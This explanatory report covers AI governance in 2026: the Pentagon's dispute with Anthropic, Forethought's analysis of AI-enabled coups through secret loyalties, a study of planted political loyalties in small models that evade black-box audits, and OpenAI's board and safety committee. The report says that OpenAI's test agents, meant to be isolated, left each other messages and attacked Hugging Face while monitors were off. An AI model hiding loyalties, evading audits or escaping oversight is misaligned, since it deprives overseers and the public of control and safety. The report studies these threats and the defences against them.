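The courts disagreed about free speech because they disagreed about why the government had acted, not because the two laws are worded differently. Lin relied on Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and on Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown partly because the company was increasingly hostile in the press. Trump and Hegseth had also acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and got into trouble only when it rejected a contract term. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the contract dispute was the reason.

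Both motives could have played a part. It is hard to know whether the Pentagon would have treated a supplier that refused quietly the same way. Lin had stronger grounds than the D.C. Circuit for seeing punishment, because she was reviewing measures that reached far beyond the Pentagon. A ban on Claude at the Treasury, for example, does not make weapons more reliable. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which looks more like an ordinary choice of supplier.

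The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. As quoted in Anthropic's later petition, the D.C. Circuit thought a prompt chance afterwards was enough, and that an earlier one would not have changed Hegseth's decision. The second point is a poor reason to skip the step, because Michael's memo contained a serious technical error that Anthropic could have pointed out before the Pentagon acted on it.

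### The end of Pentagon use and the next appeal

Lin never required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. By July, the department had completed about two-thirds of the move to other suppliers and was installing OpenAI's and Google's models on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Judge Questions Pentagon Evidence Behind Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Designation*. After the September ruling, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

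Michael was less definite on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that when CNBC asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use Claude for "war activities", supply chain work or the tasks Anthropic refused to do. His answer did not rule out other uses. Lin's order cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

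On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, with either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

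Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably hear this one, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling give the judges further reasons to take the case. Until they do, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic.

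The financial damage seems to have been smaller than Anthropic feared. It had warned that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but Harris and Cho report that its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. Lin's injunction probably helped by blocking the broadest measures. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might not have survived long enough to win in court.

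### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns as Anthropic. By 1 May, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreements covering classified systems. If the Pentagon followed Hegseth's January order, their contracts include the "any lawful use" term.

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he had a stake in the matter because a competitor was taking over his company's work. In principle, a layer that blocks requests could offer more protection than Anthropic's bans, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. But if the contract allows every lawful use, the Pentagon might be able to demand that OpenAI stop blocking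 a lawful one. The layer's value depends largely on whether it takes priority over that permission, which Amodei's criticism doesn't address.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Harris and Cho report that some members of the public objected to OpenAI's deal and uninstalled ChatGPT. The Pentagon still found replacements for Anthropic.

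### Whether contracts, refusals or laws can limit a government

The two bans stayed in Anthropic's contract as long as the Pentagon accepted them. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it might never have found out if someone had broken them. When the Pentagon no longer wanted the bans, it moved to suppliers that didn't insist on them. A contract could be a stronger limit if all the leading suppliers insisted on the same terms, or if one of them had an irreplaceable model. But then a few companies really would have a say in military policy, which is what the Pentagon objected to.

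A model's refusal can work even if the supplier cannot see how the model is being used, and could matter more as AI replaces soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order. But the evidence from this dispute is discouraging. The known refusals affected the CDC's public health work, and none of the accounts describes Claude stopping mass surveillance or an autonomous attack. Anthropic had also removed some of these obstacles from Claude Gov, whose monitoring system could not intervene. The D.C. Circuit then treated the possibility of refusal as a reason to exclude the company. A government that tests models before buying them can choose one that refuses less.

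Public law is the only one of these limits that would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. In this dispute, it protected Anthropic more than it protected the people Anthropic was worried about. Lin stopped the wider boycott within a month, but neither court was asked to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Congress could ban both uses, which would also answer the complaint that a private company was setting military policy. Someone would still have to enforce the bans inside classified programmes, and the D.C. Circuit's deference during a war suggests courts might be reluctant to.

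## Whether a small group could seize power with AI

A law against turning AI on a country's own citizens works only if somebody refuses to break it. Until now, the people who could refuse have been soldiers, officials and engineers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could do all these jobs and never refuse. A small group could then seize state power illegitimately by relying on AI instead of human cooperation, which is called an AI-enabled coup. Forethought, an Oxford research organisation that studies the consequences of very advanced AI, published the report.

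The argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that such AI was far beyond what existed then, but that many researchers and company leaders thought it plausible within 5 or 10 years.

### Why coups have needed other people

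More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few of them were in established democracies. In a military coup, part of the army takes over by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on their power one by one, as happened in Venezuela under Hugo Chávez and his successors.

Plotters may need few soldiers to carry out a coup. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. So the plotters capture a radio station, announce that the army supports them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army could be enough if the rest don't know what their colleagues think.

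But the plotters still have to persuade that tenth, and afterwards they need people to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that was so unpopular throughout society that it eventually handed power back. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summed up the rule as "no person rules alone". Forethought describes three ways AI could create an exception.

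### AI workforces loyal to a leader

The simplest way to seize power with AI is for a leader to replace people with AI that obeys only that leader. This doesn't require a secret plot. In one of Forethought's examples, a military under threat from a rival power hurries to buy robot soldiers. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he should have the robots' obedience. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders.

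In another example, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some of the engineers want the system to have wider ethical limits, but the managers reject these limits because they would reduce productivity. If no law forbids building a hidden loyalty into the next model, the system will build one if instructed.

The surveillance cases from China and Mali show that governments can already use AI to replace some staff, but an analyst's refusal to cooperate has rarely stopped a coup. Soldiers' refusal matters much more, and no government has replaced its army with AI.

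### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into an AI system, to serve one person or group. Like a spy, the system would do its official job well until it had a chance to help that person or group.

Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive of a leading AI company. Today the executive would need help from engineers, who might object or tell a journalist. If AI did the engineering, the executive could order it to make the next model personally loyal to him or her, and that model would then make its successors loyal too. Some of those successors might design or control weapons. If the military tested them when it bought them, that could be too late, because earlier models would already have taught them to pass the tests.

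Davidson told 80,000 Hours that secret loyalties were not yet a real risk in 2025, because a tester who tried enough inputs would probably expose any hidden agenda. He expects them to become possible before scheming, in which an AI system develops its own aims and conceals them. Engineers can train a secretly loyal system to pass every test, whereas a scheming system has to work out how to do so itself.

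### Exclusive access to the most capable AI

A small group could also gain an advantage by having much better AI than everyone else. Forethought expects that fewer organisations will be able to afford frontier models, and cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over $1 billion by the start of 2027. A government might merge the leading companies into one project for security reasons. Once AI can do AI research, a developer that is slightly ahead could improve its models so much faster that its lead becomes enormous.

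Within a company, too, employees might lose access to the most dangerous models while the chief executive demands an unmonitored version. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader who diverted 1% of a future project's computing power might have the equivalent of a million brilliant people planning a seizure of power. This depends on AI that can plan as well as those people. Davidson told AXRP that he expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at programming or mathematics, where developers can check a model's answers automatically.

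### One scenario, step by step

Forethought combines all three in a story set in 2030. The US government puts frontier AI development into one project under a director named Nathan Reeves. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, and his AI adviser suggests a way to prevent that.

| Step in the story | What it requires | Has anyone shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| The government creates a single project and gives Reeves broad authority | A political decision | It needs no new technology |
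| Reeves replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him | AI that can do all of AI research without people | No |
| The AI makes every later system secretly loyal to him | A loyalty that can plan, and that each model passes on to the next | Only much cruder loyalties, in small models |
| Outside testers find nothing | A loyalty that survives rigorous audits | Partly, with limited audits of small models |
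| The military deploys drones, tanks and communications with the loyalty inside | Autonomous forces that can replace soldiers | No |
| Robots surround the White House and the generals can't countermand them | All of the above | No |

The story also depends on bad decisions. The government has to give one man too much authority, and the military has to buy nearly everything from a single source. Even with the technology, a more careful government could stop Reeves at either point.

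A president could skip several of these steps. Davidson thinks a president who openly got the military's robots to obey him might not need a secret loyalty or better AI than anyone else. He would still need robots that could replace soldiers. The drone-swarm software that Russian freelancers wrote with Claude could choose targets in a simulation, but holding a capital city would be much harder.

### Searching for a planted loyalty

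In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind test in which one group trained a model with a hidden objective and others, with different amounts of access to the model, tried to find it. As Lamerton and Roger recount in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), methods that examine a model's internal workings could recover the objective. Simply questioning the model succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions.

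That objective did not serve a particular person, so Lamerton and Roger built models with an objective that did. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a small open-weight model, to favour a specific politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, for example through violence or sabotage. Otherwise it was meant to behave like a normal assistant.

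The training used about 60,000 artificial conversations, some of which taught the model to refuse when the user's views didn't fit or the politician was someone else. In new conversations, the model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time when it was supposed to, at most 2.5% of the time when the right trigger was missing, and at most 1% of the time when the conversation was about a different politician.

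Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without looking at their internal workings. They tried five methods, such as asking directly or writing the start of an answer for the model to finish, and varied how much the auditor knew. No method found the loyalty in any of the three models when the auditor did not know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, the most successful combination of method and model exposed the loyalty in 17% of 30 attempts, and many combinations still found nothing.

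An automated auditing program, which holds whole conversations with a model, did little better. It separated the loyal models from ordinary ones only when it was given both the politician and the trigger, and even then not consistently. Human reviewers saw loyal behaviour in 40 to 50% of these conversations. They also saw it in 70% of those with the smallest model before its special training, so an auditor could mistake an ordinary model for a loyal one.

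Auditors who don't know the politician or the trigger could try every combination:

test conversations = possible politicians × possible triggers × conversations per combination

Testing an AI for loyalty to any of 200 politicians, with 50 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. The test would also miss the loyalty if the right person or trigger wasn't on the lists.

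Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones and asked another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 conversations chosen at random for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were planted. When about 3% was planted, one of the three with that rating was. Finding even one planted conversation could start an investigation, although an attacker might be able to disguise the data better.

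This is strong evidence that auditors can't rely on talking to a model. It is weaker evidence about coups, because these models were small, their loyalty consisted of giving terrible advice, and they had no long-term plan to hide. The experiment also supports giving auditors much more access, as Forethought recommends. But a chief executive who planted a loyalty in a model could give auditors a clean copy of the training data, so they would also need a way to confirm that the company had trained the model on it.

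### Whether current models refuse to help

A model that refused to help people plotting to seize power would be useful even if its developer could not identify them. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of those in which someone else would lose power without the user gaining any, and 23.6% of those in which the user would take power from someone else.

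The models refused more often when more people stood to lose power. They refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a society, so they gave at least some help with more than half of the requests aimed at a society.

Many of the requests, though, could have had legitimate answers. They didn't specify illegal or violent methods, and there are lawful ways to win an election or a rival's job. A model that refused them all would be of little use to politicians or ambitious employees. Martorell and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning and sent each request only once, so the results don't show how the models would respond to a detailed plan for a coup or to someone who kept asking.

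The differences between models are more worrying because a plotter, like a hacker, could pick the model that refuses least. Average refusal rates, which include requests unrelated to power, ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%.

People in power could also write a model's standing instructions. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian tendencies in 17 models, reports that a simple authoritarian instruction from the model's operator greatly strengthened those tendencies in all but two. The test measured responses to questions and tasks, not participation in a coup, but it suggests that citizens shouldn't assume a government's version of a model will behave like the public one.

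### Rules for models, and who decides what is legitimate

Forethought wants developers to write protections into model specifications, the documents developers use in training to describe how a model should behave. Under its proposal, AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone plant secret loyalties or get around an AI company's security. Developers have partly adopted this approach. According to Martorell and colleagues, Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation.

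Forethought also wants such limits in government contracts, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how easily a government can switch to another supplier.

Deciding what counts as illegitimate is difficult. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that the United States exists because part of the British Empire broke the law to leave it. AI that always enforced the law might have prevented this. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule could make countries too rigid. He was also not confident that the US Constitution forbids a robot army that obeys only the president, so the rule might not stop the most obvious danger.

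Forethought considers three ways for an AI system to handle unclear cases, and finds a problem with each:

- The system could follow what the authors of its rules meant. But they could have intentions that nobody else can see in the text.
- It could follow the decision of a court or committee, whose members could then stage a coup themselves.
- It could decide for itself what a reasonable reading would be, and might accept a loophole that no one had anticipated.

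Davidson suggests having AI predict what the Supreme Court would decide if the judges were acting in good faith. This protects against a corrupt court, but somebody still has to train the system to recognise good faith. Forethought's firmest advice is to test models on an enormous number of unusual cases before deploying them.

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a company's written principles can't replace democratic governance. Democratic governments should have the final say, but legislatures have not yet written rules for most of these situations, and a developer can't train a model without making some choice. A sensible compromise is for companies to publish their rules and lawmakers to override them where necessary.

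### Audits, shared access and several suppliers

Rules in a specification achieve little if an executive can secretly train a model to ignore them. Forethought therefore recommends that different teams control different stages of development, that several people review all the code, and that outside auditors see the model's internal workings and training data. A company can also record a digital fingerprint of a finished model, which would reveal any later change.

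Davidson suggests that companies deposit a copy of each model with a trusted outsider, so that it can be tested again later. An executive plotting to seize power might be confident that the model would pass today's tests, but could not know what tests would exist in five years. That uncertainty would deter a cautious plotter, but not one who expected to be in power by then.

Forethought wants developers to share their most capable AI with more people, though not always with the public, so that no small group has exclusive access. It says strategic advice should generally be available to everyone, hacking tools should go first to the people who protect critical systems, and weapons research should remain restricted, with several government bodies supervising it. It also wants legislators from all major parties to know what the leading models can do, and company boards to be independent enough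 to restrain executives.

This is a reasonable answer to the access dilemma, because several independent groups can have a capability without making it public. But each additional group makes it more likely that a thief will steal the capability or a careless employee will leak it. Forethought accepts this risk because it thinks leaving a dangerous capability with one person is worse.

The military should also buy from several suppliers, so that no one can gain control of all its weapons by planting a loyalty in one supplier's AI. The suppliers would have to use AI from different developers, since a shared model could give all their products the same flaw. Davidson imagines a robot that one company's AI controls and another company's AI can shut down.

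Even with several AI suppliers, the Pentagon may not be able to do without one of them quickly. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* reports that during the strikes on Iran, US Central Command kept using Claude to process targets after the government had banned it, because the model was too deeply built into classified systems.

For autonomous weapons, Forethought proposes several further limits:

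- The weapons should refuse illegal orders.
- No single person should control enough of them to stage a coup. Either each officer would command a small group, or several people would have to approve orders to a large one.
- People should be able to turn them off remotely with a switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.
- More tentatively, fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

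Waiting for several approvals could lead to deaths in a fast battle. Requiring them would be easier for operations at home, where a coup would take place and speed matters less.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove these protections, but replies that some of them, such as a contract, need another party's consent to change. It also expects many would-be plotters to be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years preparing. This seems plausible for some company executives, but is less reassuring about a president who has already spent years weakening courts and the press.

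### Force, public consent and rival developers

Sceptics can reasonably object that a clever AI model has no army, and that a population can refuse to cooperate. Davidson replies that AI could eventually supply both the soldiers and the workers, so a ruler could survive a general strike. Even if only 10% of a robot army were secretly loyal to a would-be ruler, those robots could win if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

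But the 90% would do nothing only if their designers had chosen that response. The designers could instead train the robots to defend the elected government, though the robots would then have to judge which side that was. The reply about strikes also holds only if robots can do most of a country's physical work. Until they can, public resistance remains a strong defence against a small group, though less so against a president whom half the country supports.

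Another objection is that rival developers would keep each other in check. The hacking tests of 2026 support this so far. OpenAI and the makers of open models were only months behind Anthropic, so no company had the kind of lead that Forethought fears. Davidson accepts that even two separate developers would help a lot, because each could check the other's models for secret loyalties.

He worries that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI does the research. Rivals also offer less protection against a president than against a company, since they can't install their own software on the army's robots.

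Davidson sees other obstacles to a company coup. The model that a company trains would probably not control weapons directly. It would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems, all secretly loyal to the same person, while the military's own engineers checked them for flaws. He thinks this might be impossible. A coup by a president seems more realistic, because a president could do much of the work in public and claim legal authority for each step. Davidson thinks the danger is particularly high in countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders already face few checks.

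### How the danger compares with AI takeover

Some people think AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves, is the greater danger. Davidson ranks it first in importance and AI-enabled coups second, but thinks additional work on coups would achieve more because so few people are doing it. He also ranks coups above terrorism with AI-designed pathogens, partly because many people want power and very few want to kill everyone, though he said he hadn't thought about this comparison in depth.

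When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said "10%, but it's very made up". He gave roughly the same figure for AI takeover. He doubted two of the necessary steps, giving about a 40% chance that a leader would do something so extreme and about a 40% chance that it would work. Multiplying these gives 16%, not 10%, and he noted that the total could be higher still because either a company or a president could try. He didn't say by when. The estimate shows that he takes the danger seriously, but it is too rough to be useful for much else.

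Filan suggested that fear of AI takeover might itself prevent coups. An executive who can give a model a secret loyalty knows that models can hide their aims, and should worry that this one is hiding aims of its own. Davidson replied that the company might have much better tests than outsiders, so it could train a model to fool the outsiders' tests but not its own.

He did accept part of the point. Plotters would want to get their AI into the military before competitors did, and an executive who feared an AI takeover would hesitate to rush. This fear is a weak safeguard because it restrains only people who are careful about AI. A leader who wrongly believed that a model was loyal could still stage a successful coup and then lose power to the model.

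## Rules for the people who run AI companies

Forethought wants AI companies to have boards that can restrain their executives. OpenAI's board seemed to have that power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. But he returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

### Why the dismissal failed

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. It added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the non-profit's board stayed in charge. The board's duty was to the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work better than people) benefits all of humanity. Investors could not vote the directors out, so the board was unusually free to dismiss a chief executive.

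The directors announced on 17 November that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples, and they had not secured the support of the staff or Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to be able to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion.

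The directors gave in because they would otherwise have controlled a company with almost no staff, not because a court overturned their decision. People who try to seize a country also need others to cooperate, but here that need protected an executive from the people who were supposed to check him. If AI replaced most of the staff, a board would no longer have to fear a mass resignation, but that would help the board only if the AI obeyed it and not the chief executive.

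The episode shows less about safety, because a law firm that reviewed it for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products.

### Who holds power over OpenAI now

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so they could have sued to stop the change. They agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

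Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), several groups have power over the company:

- The Foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell major assets.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
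- The company's directors oversee the business. In decisions about safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The attorney general gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission, and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review it.

Investors and employees own most of OpenAI but can't elect its directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the OpenAI Foundation can replace those directors at any time, so it could still force out a chief executive by replacing the board. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaign group Not For Private Gain called the deal contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the company's first proposal.

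The weak point is that mostly the same people sit on both of OpenAI's boards. The only exception at first was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that the states required a second exception within a year. On 9 September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

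Kolter and Christiano are two of the Foundation's 11 directors, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, replacing the company's board takes six votes. Kolter and Christiano would need four more from colleagues who sit on the company's board themselves, and Altman is one of those colleagues.

Some directors also have business interests that could affect their judgement. The *Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares. This doesn't prove that anyone made a bad decision for money. But a rule that directors must ignore shareholders' returns is hard to enforce, because nobody can see what a director was thinking.

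When the deal was announced, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, had called the Foundation's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This goes a little too far, since the board tried to do so in 2023 and the safety committee has since had some effect.

### What the safety committee has done

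Kolter testified in court in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. It had also caused delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not resisted, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). So the committee can slow a release before any harm occurs, at least when managers cooperate. Its requests have not been tested in a serious dispute with a chief executive, and nobody has published which models were delayed or why the committee was worried.

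The attack on Hugging Face that July was a harder test, because it came out of internal testing, not a release. Not For Private Gain's account, based largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, describes several earlier warnings:

- By 12 May, agents that were supposed to be isolated had begun leaving each other messages.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
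- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- The attack began on 11 July. The monitors that read agents' private reasoning were not running on these tests.

The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about these events. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff for overseeing the company. The committee's power to halt a release would not have stopped a test. The memorandum also promises the committee a wider right to approve safety-related actions, but the contract that defines this right is not public.

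A committee like this can probably stop a chief executive who is open about a risky launch, but it is much less likely to stop one who hides a risky experiment, because the committee depends on the company for information.

### Two attempts to use the courts

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, asked a federal court to remove Altman, undo the restructuring and award $150 billion in damages. In May 2026, a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The time limits for suing were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that Musk planned to appeal.

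The verdict left the restructuring in place but did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. It also showed how hard it can be for a private person to enforce a charity's mission, even a co-founder who can afford any lawyer. Enforcing it is mainly the job of the attorneys general.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. CBS News' *California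 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

The claims rest on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation by both defendants, 80 of them would cost:

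80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though the court could count many more violations. More seriously, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. A court order could prevent the next incident, but Bonta filed the case four months after the hack, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

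### Promises that a company can rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, since a careful developer that pauses alone may fall behind a careless one. But a company with a long lead can pause without falling behind. The pledge would have mattered most in a close race, when the new policy no longer requires a pause. Anthropic made the change on its own, and no outsider could veto it.

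OpenAI's promises have weakened in a less obvious way. Its Preparedness Framework commits it to stop developing a model that reaches a "Critical" level of ability. In May 2026, the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain found that the second document leaves out the commitment to stop and applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases, not those it uses internally. The second document also allows OpenAI to seek outside input but doesn't require it, whereas the first commits the company to working with outside testers.

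The first document also had gaps. It promised that OpenAI would add safeguards for Critical models before it had such a model, but OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking without having added them. The company had paused some training and testing in August and promised to update the framework. Voluntary restraint does happen, but in this case OpenAI acted after an accident.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This could be a real improvement, because people inside a company can see tests and training runs that customers never see. But a determined chief executive could dismiss evaluators who have no protection, or keep them away from a secret project. Evaluators would be harder to ignore if they could warn a regulator without the company's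 permission.

The White House accord of 29 September is broader. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
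3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the findings and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

This arrangement would give a board information that OpenAI's safety committee may have lacked in July. However, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single method of testing, so companies can choose who examines them and how. An executive who breaks the promise risks embarrassment but faces no penalty under the accord.

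### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union have made some duties compulsory. The EU rules in the table are the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which are separate from its ban on AI-generated intimate images.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Large developers, with similar thresholds |
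| Main duties | Document models. For the most capable, also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Who checks | The EU's AI Office | State emergency office receives reports, attorney general enforces | New state office oversees, attorney general enforces |
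| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Can officials order a model's withdrawal? | Yes, from the EU market | No | No |

The EU's law comes closest to stopping a chief executive. The Commission, through its AI Office, can demand information, test models, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. But its authority depends on the European market, so it could keep a dangerous model from European customers but would struggle to stop a company in San Francisco from training the model or using it internally. A chief executive who wanted a model secretly loyal to him might never offer it for sale.

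The fines also differ greatly. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum would be $600 million. California's would be $1 million, less than half an hour of the company's revenue. A fine that small is unlikely to deter someone who expects a large profit, let alone someone who wants political power.

SB 53 makes it riskier for a developer to lie, because breaking a published framework can lead to a penalty. But the developer writes the framework, so it can lower that risk by promising less. Not For Private Gain objects to OpenAI's second framework because the penalties apply to it even though it is weaker than the first, which remains largely voluntary.

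The reporting rules have a similar limit. A report within 15 days, or even 72 hours, can help officials prevent a second accident, but only if somebody at the company notices the first. OpenAI was slow to notice one in July.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *Report Card*. A mandatory audit before each major training run could catch a dangerous plan early. A regulator would still need the power to block the run, because if the auditor can only write a report, the chief executive decides whether to go ahead.

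### Federal bills and the fight over state laws

Congress has not passed a comparable law, and several proposals would have weakened the states' laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

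The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original text would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of changes that would leave stronger state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full revised text had not yet been released.

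A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It is the only American proposal here that would clearly let officials stop a chief executive from releasing a model. Without such a power, officials used export controls against Anthropic in June.

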